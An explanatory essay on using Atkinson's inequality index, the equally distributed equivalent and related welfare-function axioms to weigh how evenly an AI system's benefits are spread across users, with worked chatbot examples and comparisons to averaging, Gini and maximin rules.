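# Atkinson's inequality index and its welfare function as a way to weigh benefits across people in AI training

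## Why an average hides who benefits from an AI system

The British economist Anthony Atkinson proposed his inequality index in 1970 as a way to compare income distributions. It comes from welfare economics, which judges how good an outcome is for a whole group of people. The index is based on a formula that turns everyone's incomes into a single figure, the income that would be as good as the actual unequal distribution if everyone had it. An adjustable number, the inequality aversion ε, sets how far that figure falls below the average. The arithmetic isn't specific to income, so a developer could apply it to the benefits that different people get from an AI system, then train the system to raise Atkinson's figure instead of an average, which developers mostly use today.

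A system can have a higher average benefit than another and still leave half its users worse off. Suppose we measure the benefit of two versions of a chatbot in hours of work saved per month. Model A saves half its users 16 hours and the other half 4 hours, while Model B saves every user 9 hours. The average is 10 under A and 9 under B, so a developer who goes by the average releases A. Half the users then save 5 fewer hours than they would have with B, and the other half save 7 more. The average is higher under A because the two groups are the same size and 7 is more than 5.

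Real AI systems serve people unevenly. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites a study in which AI models correctly answered 79% of questions about everyday US culture and 12% of questions about Ethiopian culture. Answer quality also varies with the user's fluency in English. In *Lost in Translation*, Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026) took real writing requests from Chinese-speaking users, produced English versions at controlled levels of fluency, and gave 5,000 of them to 34 models. One extra point of fluency on a four-point scale was associated with an answer 0.04 to 0.14 points better on a five-point scale, depending on the aspect of fluency. A tenfold increase in model size was associated with a gain of about 0.21 points. The grader was a language model whose marks agreed only moderately with those of human raters, so the exact sizes should be treated with some caution. An earlier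 paper, *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (2024), similarly reports that every model did worse to some degree for users with less education or weaker English. One suggested cause is that human raters who know little about a topic may reward answers that confirm what they already believe during training.

### From human judgments to a training objective

A training objective is the number that training pushes an AI system to raise (a reward) or lower (a loss). Training does this by changing the system's policy, the rule by which it responds to each input. A chatbot's policy assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. When the prompt is an arithmetic problem, a program can check the answer and assign the reward. Nobody can write such a program for most of what people ask a chatbot, so developers rely on human judgment.

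The standard way to train a language model on human judgments is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Lambert's *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) divides it into three steps. Developers first train a language model that can follow a user's request. They then collect human judgments of its answers and use them to train a reward model, a second model that takes a prompt and an answer and returns a score. Finally, they train the language model, now called the policy, to produce answers that score well.

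Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for help in replying to a letter about a rent increase. The chatbot drafts two replies, a long one that cites the relevant law and a short one in plain words. Five people compare them; three prefer the long draft and two the short one. To turn such votes into scores, developers usually rely on the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that the chance of preferring one answer to another depends only on the difference of their scores, *r*₁ and *r*₂:

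P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 / (1 + e^−(*r*₁ − *r*₂))

If the reward model could fit this one pair exactly, three votes out of five would put the long draft's score ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, above the other draft's. Only the gap matters, so scores of 0.41 and 0 fit the votes as well as scores of 100.41 and 100. Training then moves the policy toward high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model, and the long draft becomes more likely for every tenant who asks.

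The score gap leaves out how strongly the two dissenters disagreed. It is 0.41 whether they liked the short draft slightly better or could not follow the long one at all. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) explains that the method treats annotators (the people who supply the judgments) as interchangeable, and their disagreements as noise around a shared truth. In practice, the reward model may not even preserve how close the vote was. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) compared reward models' score gaps on contested pairs of answers with their gaps on pairs where annotators agreed, and found them similar in size, even in models trained on every annotator's label.

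Economists will recognise the problem. In Rawat (2026), in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, the point is that pooled comparisons from many people do not recover a neutral "human preference". They yield a score that depends on whom the developers sampled, how they modelled the labels and which loss they minimised. (Under idealised conditions the resulting ranking matches that of an eighteenth-century voting rule.)

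RLHF is now only part of the training process. Lambert places it beside instruction tuning, which teaches a model to answer requests, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, where an automatic check replaces the human judge. Automatic checks still leave open how benefits are distributed across people, because a developer who maximises the average share of correct answers is averaging over whoever asked.

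### The average as a choice about distribution

Rosenfeld and Xu (2025), in *Welfare as a Guiding Principle for Machine Learning*, argue that an unweighted average is never neutral, because weighting everyone's benefit equally takes a position on how benefits should be distributed. Their example is predictive accuracy. If a correct prediction counts as a benefit of 1 and a wrong one as 0, accuracy is the average benefit across the population. A classifier that spreads its errors evenly therefore scores the same as one that makes the same number of errors on a single group.

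A model's average score also depends on whether the developer averages over conversations or people, even when the models and the users' experience of each conversation stay the same. If the figures for models A and B are benefit per conversation, and the users who get 16 from A talk to it three times as often as the users who get 4, A's average over conversations is 13. If the users who get 4 are the ones who talk to it three times as often, that average is 7 and A loses to B. A's average over people is 10 in both cases.

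The same decision arises with annotators. A reward model fitted to pooled comparisons gives the most influence to the annotators who supplied the most comparisons. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) summarizes annotation data once with equal weight for each pair of answers and once with equal weight for each annotator, which keeps prolific annotators from dominating. The two results differed by less than one point in every category. The choice of weighting therefore made little difference in that dataset, but it could matter more in one where the most prolific annotators have unusual preferences.

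The economist John Harsanyi gave a famous argument for averaging in 1955, and *The Sign Estimator* (2025) cites it as the motivation for adding up users' utilities in RLHF. Suppose each person's preferences between gambles obey the standard axioms of expected utility, society's preferences obey them too and treat people symmetrically, and society is indifferent between two gambles whenever every individual is. Then society must rank outcomes by the sum of individual utilities. Here, utilities are numbers that describe how people themselves weigh risks. If a user prefers a certain 9 to an even chance of 16 or 4, those numbers are not the user's utilities in this sense, because the gamble averages 10. Hours saved, ratings and reward scores may all fail this test, in which case Harsanyi's theorem does not justify adding them up.

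### What a social welfare function has to settle

A social welfare function turns a list of individual benefits into one number for the whole group. These numbers can be used to rank distributions of benefits by how desirable they are, which *Fairness Behind a Veil of Ignorance* (2018) describes as the function's purpose. The average is one such function. Using a different one in training requires four decisions.

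The result depends partly on who is counted. In RLHF a small number of annotators stand in for everyone, and the right way to pick them depends on their role. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026) describes three roles. If annotators extend the designers' judgment, designers should pick people likely to judge as they would. If annotators supply evidence, expertise matters, and developers may exclude those who lack it. If annotators' authority comes from speaking for the population, they should be a random, representative sample. If all five judges of the tenant's letter come from the half of users who get 16 from model A, no later formula can recover the other half's benefits. Developers may also count groups instead of individuals, as Cousins (2021) does in *An Axiomatic Theory of Provably-Fair Welfare-Centric Machine Learning*, which defines welfare over the average benefit of each group.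 This can hide inequality within groups. If the users who get 16 and the users who get 4 are evenly mixed in two countries, both countries average 10 under A, and the calculation shows no inequality.

Another decision is what to measure. Rosenfeld and Xu describe a school that trains a model to predict which students would pass an exam with extra help, and admits those students to the programme. The model counts passes but has no information about how much a pass is worth to each student, which a measure of benefit would need. Any such measure assumes cardinal utility and interpersonal comparability. Cardinal utility measures benefit on a scale where the sizes of differences have meaning, as well as their order. On a cardinal scale the step from 9 to 16 is larger than the step from 4 to 9, whereas an ordinal scale records only that 16 is higher than 9 and 9 is higher than 4. Interpersonal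 comparability is the assumption that different people's benefits can be measured on the same scale. Without it, we could not weigh the 7 that one half of the users gain from model A against the 5 that the other half lose.

*When to Ask a Question* (2026), a study of when generative AI tools should ask the user for clarification, weights inequality using a family of welfare functions with one parameter, ε. At ε = 0, welfare is the utilitarian sum, which ranks models as the average does, so A ranks higher. At ε = 1, it is the product of benefits, known as Nash welfare. For one user from each half, the product is 16 × 4 = 64 under A and 9 × 9 = 81 under B, so B ranks higher. As ε grows without bound, only the worst-off user matters, and B again ranks higher, 9 to 4. In an example from Halpern and colleagues, an answer worth 2 to everyone has the same average benefit as one worth 3 to half the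 people and 1 to the rest, but the product favours the first.

How much to favor the worst-off is a practical question as well as a moral one. A plain mean across groups can hide that the system keeps under-serving some of them. Training on the worst-off group alone discards what the other groups report, and learning may stall once that group improves. *APPA* (2026), a method for combining rewards from several groups during RLHF, instead gives every group some weight and shifts the weights toward groups with low rewards so far.

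A developer must also decide whether to average over luck before measuring inequality. Suppose that A's benefits are random, so that each user gets 16 in half of all conversations and 4 in the other half. Each user's expected benefit is then 10. A developer who averages over luck first finds no inequality, and A is better than B for everyone. A developer who applies the inequality aversion to what people actually receive on a given day still finds inequality between those who get 16 and those who get 4. *When to Ask a Question* uses the second method, measuring welfare over realised outcomes. Both methods are defensible, and they can lead a developer to choose different models from the same data.

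### Objective, constraint or measurement

A developer who has settled all this can still use the result in different ways. Much research on fair machine learning keeps the ordinary objective and adds a constraint on gaps between groups. If the two halves of the user base may differ by at most 5, model A, with a gap of 12, fails and B passes. A model that gives everyone 3 also passes, but a model that gives one half 16 and the other half 9 fails, although nobody is worse off under it than under B. Something similar can happen in practice. Cousins points to work showing that tighter fairness constraints can lower the benefit even of the disadvantaged group. Constraining the welfare function itself avoids some of this. *Fairness through Social Welfare Optimization* (2021) describes such a method, by Heidari and colleagues, which trains a standard model subject to a condition on total social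 welfare. Because that total is a plain sum of utilities, any concern for equality must come from how the method defines each person's utility.

Developers can also leave training unchanged and measure inequality afterwards. *Fairness through Experimentation* (2020) uses the Atkinson index this way in A/B tests, where a company gives two versions of a product to different users and compares the results. It applies the index to ordinary metrics such as sessions, page views or job applications, and the index does not change just because the user base grows. A team testing A against B would learn that A spreads its benefits less evenly, but would still have to decide whether the extra point of average benefit was worth the greater inequality.

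If the training objective includes a distributional term, the developer has to make that decision before training begins by choosing a value of ε, which then affects every update to the policy. Rosenfeld and Xu find that alignment research, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, has not yet made welfare an explicit part of its design, so such terms are mostly absent. Atkinson's framework might supply one, since its single parameter covers the range from the plain average to the worst-off person. But Atkinson built it for incomes, which have a common unit and a meaningful zero and belong to people a statistician can count. A reward model's scores have no common unit or meaningful zero, and an AI system can change who its users are.

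## The Atkinson index and the equally distributed equivalent

The British economist Hugh Dalton set out the idea behind Atkinson's index fifty years before the index itself, in *The Measurement of the Inequality of Incomes* (Dalton, 1920). He thought the trouble with unequal incomes is that people would have had more welfare if the same total had been shared equally. He compared this to a farmer with land in several districts, who minds uneven rain only because of the crops lost to it. Dalton therefore argued that economists should not measure the spread of incomes the way a biologist measures the spread of a physical trait.

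To measure that loss, Dalton assumed that people's welfare can be added up, that income produces welfare in the same way for everyone, and that each extra pound adds less welfare than the one before. Under these assumptions, splitting a fixed total income equally gives the most welfare. He defined inequality as the total welfare an equal split would give, divided by the total welfare people actually have.

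Getting a number out of this takes a formula that links income to welfare. One that Dalton considered is the logarithm of income plus a constant *c*. Applied to model A, with its 16 and 4 hours, the measure is

(log 10 + *c*) / (log 8 + *c*)

The 10 is what everyone would get from an equal split, and the 8 comes from averaging log 16 and log 4, which gives log 8. The constant *c* sets how much benefit counts as zero welfare. If zero welfare means saving one hour, *c* is 0 and the ratio is 1.107, so an equal split would give about 11% more welfare. If it means saving one minute, the ratio is 1.036 and the gain is under 4%. Measured inequality falls by two thirds even though the users and their hours are the same, because we moved the zero point, and nobody knows how to determine where that point should be.

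Dalton saw at least part of the difficulty. He preferred a different formula, in which welfare approaches a ceiling as income grows. But this formula requires knowing the lowest income that yields any positive welfare, which he admitted was hard to estimate. The calculations were also laborious by hand, and the statistics of the time were poor. For practical work he instead used conventional measures of spread, after checking whether they fall when a richer person gives money to a poorer one.

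The Italian statistician Corrado Gini, whose own index is still the most widely used, replied to Dalton in 1921. Gini said that the Italian methods were meant to estimate the inequality of incomes, not of welfare, so Dalton was comparing unlike things, as Aaberge, Bourguignon and colleagues (2017) recount in *Tony Atkinson and His Legacy*. That disagreement never quite ended, and a more recent essay, *In defense of equality (without welfare economics)*, takes Gini's side. Dalton's approach was neglected for almost five decades, and Hauser (2023) tries to explain why in *Welfare, state, and values*.

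### Measuring the loss in units of benefit

Two economists independently revived Dalton's approach. Serge-Christophe Kolm published first, in 1969. According to Aaberge and colleagues, Atkinson learned of Kolm's paper only after a journal had accepted his own, *On the measurement of inequality* (1970). Atkinson kept Dalton's link between inequality and welfare but replaced his ratio of two amounts of welfare with a ratio of two incomes, which have an unambiguous zero.

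The derivation is short. Let *u* be a person's benefit, and let *f*(*u*) be what that benefit contributes to social welfare. The function *f* always rises with *u*, but by less and less, which mathematicians call concave. Social welfare is the average of *f* over all *n* people. The equally distributed equivalent (EDE) is the benefit which, if everyone had it, would give the same social welfare as the actual distribution:

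*f*(EDE) = [*f*(*u*₁) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ)] / *n*

Dalton's constant drops out. Adding *c* to *f* raises both sides of the equation by *c*, so the EDE stays the same. Multiplying *f* by a positive number doesn't change it either. Schwartz and Winship explain in *The Welfare Approach to Measuring Inequality* that Dalton's ratio requires a welfare scale with a true zero, like weight, while Atkinson's index needs only a scale on which differences have meaning, like temperature in Celsius. The zero of the benefit itself still matters, because 16 hours is four times 4 hours only when we count from no hours.

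Atkinson then chose a particular family of functions:

*f*(*u*) = *u*^(1−ε) / (1−ε), or log *u* when ε = 1

These are the only functions of this additive kind, apart from changes of zero and unit, that leave the index unchanged when everyone's benefit doubles. The slope of *f* is *u*^(−ε), so the value of an extra unit falls as a person's benefit rises, and it falls faster for larger ε. Putting this *f* into the definition of the EDE, cancelling the 1−ε on both sides and taking the root gives

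EDE = [(*u*₁^(1−ε) + … + *u*ₙ^(1−ε)) / *n*]^(1/(1−ε))

When ε is 1 the same steps give log EDE = the average of the logs, and the EDE is the geometric mean. All of these are power means, a family that also contains the ordinary average (ε = 0) and the harmonic mean (ε = 2). The Atkinson index is the share of the average that inequality uses up:

index = 1 − EDE / mean

For model A at ε = 0.5, we take the square roots of 16 and 4, average them to get 3, and square the result, so the EDE is 9. At ε = 1, the EDE is the square root of 16 × 4, or 8. At ε = 2, we average the reciprocals, 1/16 and 1/4, to get 5/32, and take the reciprocal of that to get 6.4. Model B saves everyone 9 hours, so its EDE is 9 for every ε.

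| ε | EDE of model A | Index of model A | EDE of model B | Better model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 9 | A |
| 0.5 | 9 | 0.10 | 9 | Tie |
| 1 | 8 | 0.20 | 9 | B |
| 2 | 6.4 | 0.36 | 9 | B |

An index of 0.20 means that a developer with ε = 1 would accept a 20% cut in the total hours saved if the rest went equally to everyone. As ε grows without bound, A's EDE falls towards 4.

Rearranging the definition of the index gives EDE = mean × (1 − index). Since *f* always rises, a distribution with a higher EDE also has higher social welfare, so this product ranks distributions exactly as the full welfare function does. Creedy (2021), in *Comparing Income Distributions Using Atkinson's Measure of Inequality*, calls it an abbreviated welfare function because it needs only two numbers, the mean and the index. It also shows how large a rise in the mean offsets a rise in the index. If the index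 rises by 20%, from 0.25 to 0.30, the EDE falls from 75% to 70% of the mean, and a rise of about 7% in the mean makes up for it. In the running example, A would match B at ε = 1 if it saved its users 18 and 4.5 hours. The index would still be 0.20, but the mean would be 11.25 and the EDE 9.

The index alone is a bad training objective, for the same reason that a limit on the gap between groups is. A model that saves everyone only 3 hours gets a perfect score of 0. Training to raise the EDE avoids this problem because any increase in anyone's benefit raises it.

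### Reading ε as a leaky bucket

Few people have an opinion about whether ε should be 0.5 or 2. Creedy describes the thought experiment Atkinson offered as a guide. A judge moves money from a richer person to a poorer one in a leaky bucket, and we ask how much can leak before the judge would rather not move it.

The slope of *f* determines how much an extra minute counts for each user. A minute for a user who saves 4 hours counts (16/4)^ε times as much as a minute for a user who saves 16, which is 2 times as much at ε = 0.5, 4 times at ε = 1 and 16 times at ε = 2. Saved hours can't be moved directly from one chatbot user to another, so the bucket here is a change in the system's policy. For example, the developer might train it to write plainer answers, which helps the users who save 4 hours and slightly annoys those who save 16. At ε = 1, a small change of this kind is worth making if the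 first group gains more than one minute for every four the second group loses, so up to three quarters of the time given up can leak away. The limit is one half at ε = 0.5 and fifteen sixteenths at ε = 2.

In the standard version of the question, one person has twice the income of the other, and the share that must arrive is 2^(−ε). At ε = 1, half the money must arrive. In Creedy's example, ε = 0.2 and the judge tolerates a leak of only 13%. Schwartz and Winship point out that the formula can also be used to infer ε from a person's answer. Someone who insists that at least 70 cents of each dollar arrive has an ε of about 0.5. Researchers have asked people questions like this in surveys.

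These figures hold only for small transfers. Replacing A with B takes 7 hours from each user in the better-off half and gives 5 to each user in the other half, so 2 hours in 7, or 29%, are lost. A developer with ε = 0.5 tolerates a leak of one half for the first minute transferred, but the tolerable leak shrinks as the two groups get closer and reaches zero when they are equal. Over the whole move from A to B it is exactly 2 in 7, which is why the table has A and B tied. At ε = 1, taking the better-off users from 16 hours down to 9 is worthwhile if the others reach at least 7.1 hours, so the tolerable leak over the whole move is about 56%, compared with 75% for a small transfer. Anyone who tries to work out their own ε from a leaky bucket should therefore be clear about how large a transfer they are picturing.

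### When the choice of ε does not matter

In some comparisons every positive ε gives the same answer. Economists find these comparisons with the Lorenz curve, which plots the share of the total that goes to the worst-off 10%, 20% and so on. Under model A, the worse-off half of users get 20% of the hours saved. Suppose a retrained version of A saves the better-off half 14 hours each and the worse-off half 6. The average is still 10, but the worse-off half now get 30% of the total, and the new Lorenz curve lies above the old one everywhere except at its two ends.

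Atkinson proved that if two distributions have the same mean and one Lorenz curve is never below the other and somewhere above it, then every social welfare function that adds up an increasing, strictly concave *f* across people gives a higher value to the distribution with the higher curve. If the curves cross, some of these functions give a higher value to one distribution and some to the other.

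The first half of the theorem holds because a series of transfers from better-off to worse-off people can always turn the lower curve into the higher one. Here, one transfer of 2 hours turns 16 and 4 into 14 and 6. Each transfer adds more to *f* for the worse-off person than it takes away for the better-off one. The second half holds because two judges with concave *f* can disagree when the curves cross. If one judge ignores nearly all benefit above a low threshold and the other does so only above a high threshold, suitable thresholds make them rank the two distributions in opposite orders. Foster, Majumdar and Mitra (1990) call the result surprising because economists had thought of the Lorenz curve mainly as a way to describe inequality, and it turned out to show when a whole class of value judgments agree.

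Models A and B have different means, so the theorem doesn't apply to them directly. Foster and colleagues mention a 1983 extension by Anthony Shorrocks that covers such cases. It multiplies the height of each Lorenz curve by the mean, so the curve adds up actual benefits instead of shares. Halfway along, A's curve is at 2 (half the population times 4 hours) and B's is at 4.5. At the end, A's is at 10 and B's is at 9. The curves cross, so the choice between A and B depends on ε. A model that gave one half 16 hours and the other half 9 would rank above B for every ε, because its curve is never below B's.

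With real data, crossings seem to be the normal case. Schwartz and Winship took income figures for twelve countries from around 1950, collected by the economist Simon Kuznets, and compared every pair. In 50 of the 66 pairs the Lorenz curves crossed. India and the United States were one such pair:

| | India | United States |
|---|---|---|
| Income share of the poorest 20% | 7.8% | 4.8% |
| Income share of the poorest 40% | 17.0% | 15.8% |
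| Income share of the poorest 60% | 28.5% | 32.0% |
| Income share of the poorest 80% | 44.5% | 54.3% |
| Atkinson index at ε = 0.5 | 0.188 | 0.130 |
| Atkinson index at ε = 1 | 0.295 | 0.242 |
| Atkinson index at ε = 2 | 0.397 | 0.420 |
| Atkinson index at ε = 4 | 0.475 | 0.605 |

The poorest Indians had a larger share of their country's income than the poorest Americans had of theirs, but the richest Indians also had a much larger share than the richest Americans. The index therefore ranks the United States as more equal at low ε, where the top of the distribution matters more, and India as more equal at high ε, where the bottom dominates. The two countries tie at an ε of about 1.75. In the 1970 paper, Atkinson had already applied the index to international data and found that the ranking of countries is highly sensitive to ε.

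Schwartz and Winship note that when two Lorenz curves cross only once, as these do, the ranking changes at a single cutoff value of ε. A developer with no firm view about inequality can therefore choose between finished models A and B by deciding only whether ε is above or below 0.5, which the leaky bucket makes fairly easy. During training, however, the developer needs a specific value of ε, because the system can move in many directions at every update, each with its own cutoff.

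### Does the index measure inequality?

The economist Amartya Sen objected that the index mixes up how unequal a distribution is with how much somebody minds the inequality. Model A's index can be anything from 0 to nearly 0.6, depending on ε, even though its users save 16 and 4 hours in every case. At ε = 0 the index is 0 for every distribution, including one where a single person has everything. In ordinary speech, 16 and 4 are unequal whether or not anyone minds, so an index that drops to 0 when nobody minds seems to measure how sharply *f* bends at least as much as it measures inequality.

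Sen also wrote in 1997 that the 1970 paper had revived "a basically utilitarian perspective" on inequality, though he thought this was productive. LIS (2017), an income research data centre that Atkinson once headed, quotes the remark and replies that the formulation is not inherently utilitarian. I think comparing Dalton's *f* with Atkinson's shows that both views have some merit.

 

Dalton treated *f* as a claim about how much welfare people really get from their income, while Atkinson used it to express the values of whoever is judging the distribution. The formula is the same whether the sixteenth hour saved counts for less than the fourth because it is less useful to the person who saves it or because the judge gives priority to people who have saved fewer hours.

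The usual answer to Sen's main objection is that other indices also involve value judgments, but hidden ones. Brandolini, Jenkins and Micklewright (2018) argue in *Anthony Barnes Atkinson* that no inequality index is purely statistical, because each gives more weight to some part of the distribution. The twelve-country data support this, since India ranks anywhere from third to eleventh most equal depending on which of four conventional measures one uses. Schwartz and Winship found that the standard deviation of log incomes ranks the countries exactly as the Atkinson index does when ε is between 1.81 and 1.84. The Gini index gives nearly the same ranking as an ε between 0.55 and 0.95. A researcher who picks one of these measures because it is familiar has in effect picked a range for ε without saying so.

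The Gini index also has an EDE, which Creedy explains comes from weighting people by rank, with the most weight on the poorest. Model A has a Gini index of 0.3, so its Gini-based EDE is 10 × (1 − 0.3) = 7, and B again ranks higher. Atkinson's formula gives 7 when ε is about 1.6, well outside the range that matched the Gini rankings of countries. The country comparison matched rankings and this one matches a single value, so they are not quite alike, but they suggest that the Gini index's implicit aversion to inequality varies with the data.

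This answer works better for decisions than for description. Sen is still right that "model A has an inequality of 0.2" means little without the value of ε. A developer who wants to tell the public how unevenly a system serves people would do better to publish the 16 and the 4, or the index at several values of ε, as Schwartz and Winship recommend to researchers who are unsure which value to use. The objection matters less for a training objective, which only has to choose between distributions.

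## Axioms behind the Atkinson family and its rivals

To get his formula, Atkinson added up a function of each person's benefit and picked the functions that leave the index unchanged when everyone's benefit doubles. Both choices follow from more basic conditions on a welfare function, which economists call axioms. Anyone who objects to Atkinson's EDE as a training objective has to reject at least one of these axioms, and rejecting different axioms leads to different rival formulas.

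Cousins restated the axioms for machine learning in 2021. Let *u* = (*u*₁, …, *u*ₙ) be the list of everyone's benefits, all above zero, and let *W*(*u*) be the group's welfare.

### What the axioms ask for

Monotonicity requires welfare to rise whenever one person's benefit rises and nobody else's changes. For any person *i* and any δ > 0,

*W*(*u*₁, …, *u*ᵢ + δ, …, *u*ₙ) > *W*(*u*)

An AI system trained on such a function is never rewarded for making an answer worse for somebody. Measures of pure equality, such as the Atkinson index on its own, can reward this. In *A Welfarist Perspective on Fair Generation Curtailment* (2026), a paper on sharing out cuts among electricity generators, a grid operator who minimises the variance can end up cutting back every generator needlessly.

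Symmetry requires welfare to stay the same when people swap places:

*W*(*u*₂, *u*₁, *u*₃, …, *u*ₙ) = *W*(*u*), and likewise for every other reordering

Symmetry allows a chatbot to serve people unequally, but it doesn't allow the developer to count a paying customer's hour for more than a free user's. A company that sells subscriptions may not want to accept that. When the list contains groups instead of individuals, the axiom needs weights for their sizes. *Revisiting Fair-PAC Learning and the Axioms of Cardinal Welfare* (Cousins, 2023) adds that splitting a group into two smaller ones with the same benefit must not change welfare.

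Continuity rules out sudden jumps. If one distribution is strictly better than another, it must still be better after a small enough change in anyone's benefit. Formally, for every *u*,

the sets {*v* : *W*(*v*) ≥ *W*(*u*)} and {*v* : *W*(*v*) ≤ *W*(*u*)} are closed

which means that each contains its own limit points. Developers only have estimates of what users gain, so they have a practical reason to want this. Without it, an arbitrarily small measurement error could reverse a clear verdict.

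Independence of unconcerned people, also known as separability, says that people whom a decision doesn't affect should not influence it. Suppose a developer is choosing between two policies that give some users the benefits *x* or *y*. The remaining users get the same under both policies, either *a* or *b*. Then

*W*(*a*, *x*) ≤ *W*(*a*, *y*) implies *W*(*b*, *x*) ≤ *W*(*b*, *y*)

If the developer is deciding how the chatbot should answer tenants, and its answers to programmers stay the same, the choice does not depend on whether the programmers save 1 hour or 100.

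Independence of common scale says that multiplying all benefits by the same positive number α never changes a ranking:

*W*(*u*) ≤ *W*(*v*) implies *W*(α*u*) ≤ *W*(α*v*)

This axiom applies both to changes of unit and to changes in the benefits themselves. Switching from hours to minutes multiplies every figure by 60, which shouldn't affect the ranking. But the axiom also requires that if B, with 9 hours each for two people, is better than A, with 16 and 4, then 90 hours each is better than 160 and 40. People can reasonably disagree with that value judgment.

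The last axiom is the transfer principle. If person *i* has less than person *j*, and δ is at most half the gap between them, then

*W*(…, *u*ᵢ + δ, …, *u*ⱼ − δ, …) ≥ *W*(*u*)

Moving from 16 and 4 to 14 and 6 is therefore never a loss. Cousins shows that the full principle follows from the other axioms and a weaker requirement, that some transfer from the best-off to the worst-off, however small, does no harm. So someone who accepts the other axioms cannot consistently accept small transfers of this kind but object to continuing until everyone is equal.

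### From the axioms to a power mean

With at least three people, the first four axioms leave only welfare functions of the form

*W*(*u*) = *F*(*f*(*u*₁) + … + *f*(*u*ₙ))

where *F* and *f* are continuous and increasing. Independence does most of the work here. If the trade-off among some people never depends on the others, each person's benefit must make its own separate contribution, and symmetry then makes *f* the same for everyone. Adding common scale narrows *f* to powers and logarithms. The whole result is known as the Debreu–Gorman theorem, after the economists Gérard Debreu and Terence Gorman.

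Fine (2019), in *A Note on the Relationship between Additive Separability and Decomposability*, gives a short derivation of the second step. Let *f*′ be the slope of *f*. The ratio *f*′(*x*)/*f*′(*y*) is the value of a little more benefit for someone at *x*, relative to someone at *y*. It is the exchange rate behind the leaky bucket. Common scale requires this rate to stay the same when both benefits are multiplied by any number *t*:

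*f*′(*x*) / *f*′(*y*) = *f*′(*tx*) / *f*′(*ty*)

Differentiating with respect to *t* and then setting *t* = 1 gives

*x f*″(*x*) / *f*′(*x*) = *y f*″(*y*) / *f*′(*y*)

The left side depends only on *x* and the right side only on *y*, so both must equal a constant. If we call the constant −ε, the slope of *f* is proportional to *u*^(−ε), so *f* is Atkinson's *u*^(1−ε)/(1−ε), or log *u* when ε = 1. The transfer principle excludes negative ε but allows ε = 0, which gives the plain average. Harsanyi's theorem singles out that case with further axioms about gambles.

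The function *F* is still open. At ε = 1, a developer could report model A's welfare as 4.16 (the sum of the logs of 16 and 4), as 64 (their product) or as 8 (their geometric mean). All three rank distributions identically, but only the last is a number of hours. Cousins adds two axioms to settle this:

*W*(α*u*) = α*W*(*u*) and *W*(1, …, 1) = 1

Under the first axiom, doubling all benefits doubles welfare. The second fixes the scale, so that if everyone saves 9 hours, welfare is 9 hours. The only functions left are the power means, which are Atkinson's EDEs. Because they measure welfare in hours, a developer can say that a user who saves 4 hours is 4 hours below a group welfare of 8 hours. That comparison would make no sense with a sum of logs. *Learning Social Welfare Functions* (2024) uses this result to limit its search for a decision-maker's welfare function to weighted power means.

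With only two people, independence adds nothing to monotonicity, because once one person is unaffected, the other's gain or loss decides the matter. The axioms therefore lead to the power means only when there are at least three people. *GTAlign* (2025) trains a language model on a joint score for two parties, the user's welfare *U* and the model's own welfare *L*, so the axioms don't justify its starting from the power means. From these it chooses the geometric mean, √(*UL*), partly because the score should be zero whenever either party gets nothing. That condition holds for every ε of 1 or more, so it doesn't single out the geometric mean.

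Cousins treats conditions of this kind as optional extra axioms that narrow the range of ε. If a gain must raise welfare even when somebody else has nothing, ε must be below 1. (At ε = 1, one user with zero benefit brings the geometric mean to zero, and nothing the system does for other users counts.) If welfare must approach zero whenever anyone's benefit does, ε must be at least 1. If welfare must stay below some ceiling however much a single person gains, ε must be above 1. This third condition addresses the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", a being that gets so much out of every resource that a utilitarian would give it everything. At ε = 2, for example, a model that leaves half its users at 4 hours can never score more than 8, so it can never match B.

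### Giving up independence: weights by rank

The two axioms that are easiest to reject are independence and common scale. Dropping either leads to a well-known rival, and a third rival, maximin, gives up strict monotonicity and independence. Here is how they judge the two models:

| Rule | Main axiom given up | Model A | Model B | When B ranks higher |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atkinson, ε = 1 | None | 8 | 9 | ε above 0.5 |
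| Generalized Gini, weights 3/4 and 1/4 | Independence | 7 | 9 | Worse-off half has a weight above 7/12 |
| Kolm–Pollak, κ = 0.1 per hour | Common scale | 8.3 | 9 | κ above about 0.057 |
| Maximin | Strict monotonicity | 4 | 9 | Always |

Independence forbids a developer to care about how one user stands relative to others. The generalized Gini function allows it. Sort the benefits from lowest to highest, *u*₍₁₎ ≤ … ≤ *u*₍ₙ₎, and give each a weight that depends on its rank:

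*W*(*u*) = *w*₁*u*₍₁₎ + … + *w*ₙ*u*₍ₙ₎, with *w*₁ ≥ … ≥ *w*ₙ and weights that add up to 1

The ordinary Gini index corresponds to weights of 5/9, 3/9 and 1/9 for three people, ordered from the smallest benefit to the largest. Suppose the developer can save two of them either 16 and 4 hours or 8 hours each, without affecting the third. If the third saves nothing, the equal option scores higher, at 3.6 against 3.1. If the third saves 20 hours, the unequal option scores higher, at 9.8 against 9.3. The ranking changes because the third person's hours determine which weights apply to the other two. The lower of the two counts three times as much as the higher when the third saves nothing, but only 5/3 times as much when the third saves 20 hours.

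I find it hard to see why the third person should have this effect, and I would count the example against rank weights. But some benefits depend on what others get. If a chatbot helps people apply for the same job, better help for one applicant makes the others' letters less likely to succeed. A developer can still keep independence by measuring each applicant's chance of getting the job instead of the quality of the letter. Someone who thinks inequality is bad even when it makes nobody's life worse will still reject independence.

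Rank weights can also be interpreted in terms of uncertainty. *Algorithms and Analysis for Optimizing Robust Objectives in Fair Machine Learning* (Cousins, 2023) describes a game in which a player designs a world without knowing who they will be in it, and an opponent then chooses. An opponent with a free choice always picks the worst-off person, so the player does best to maximise the minimum benefit. If the opponent must instead use a lottery that gives neither half of the users more than a 3/4 chance, the lowest expected benefit it can impose under model A is 0.75 × 4 + 0.25 × 16 = 7, which is the Gini figure.

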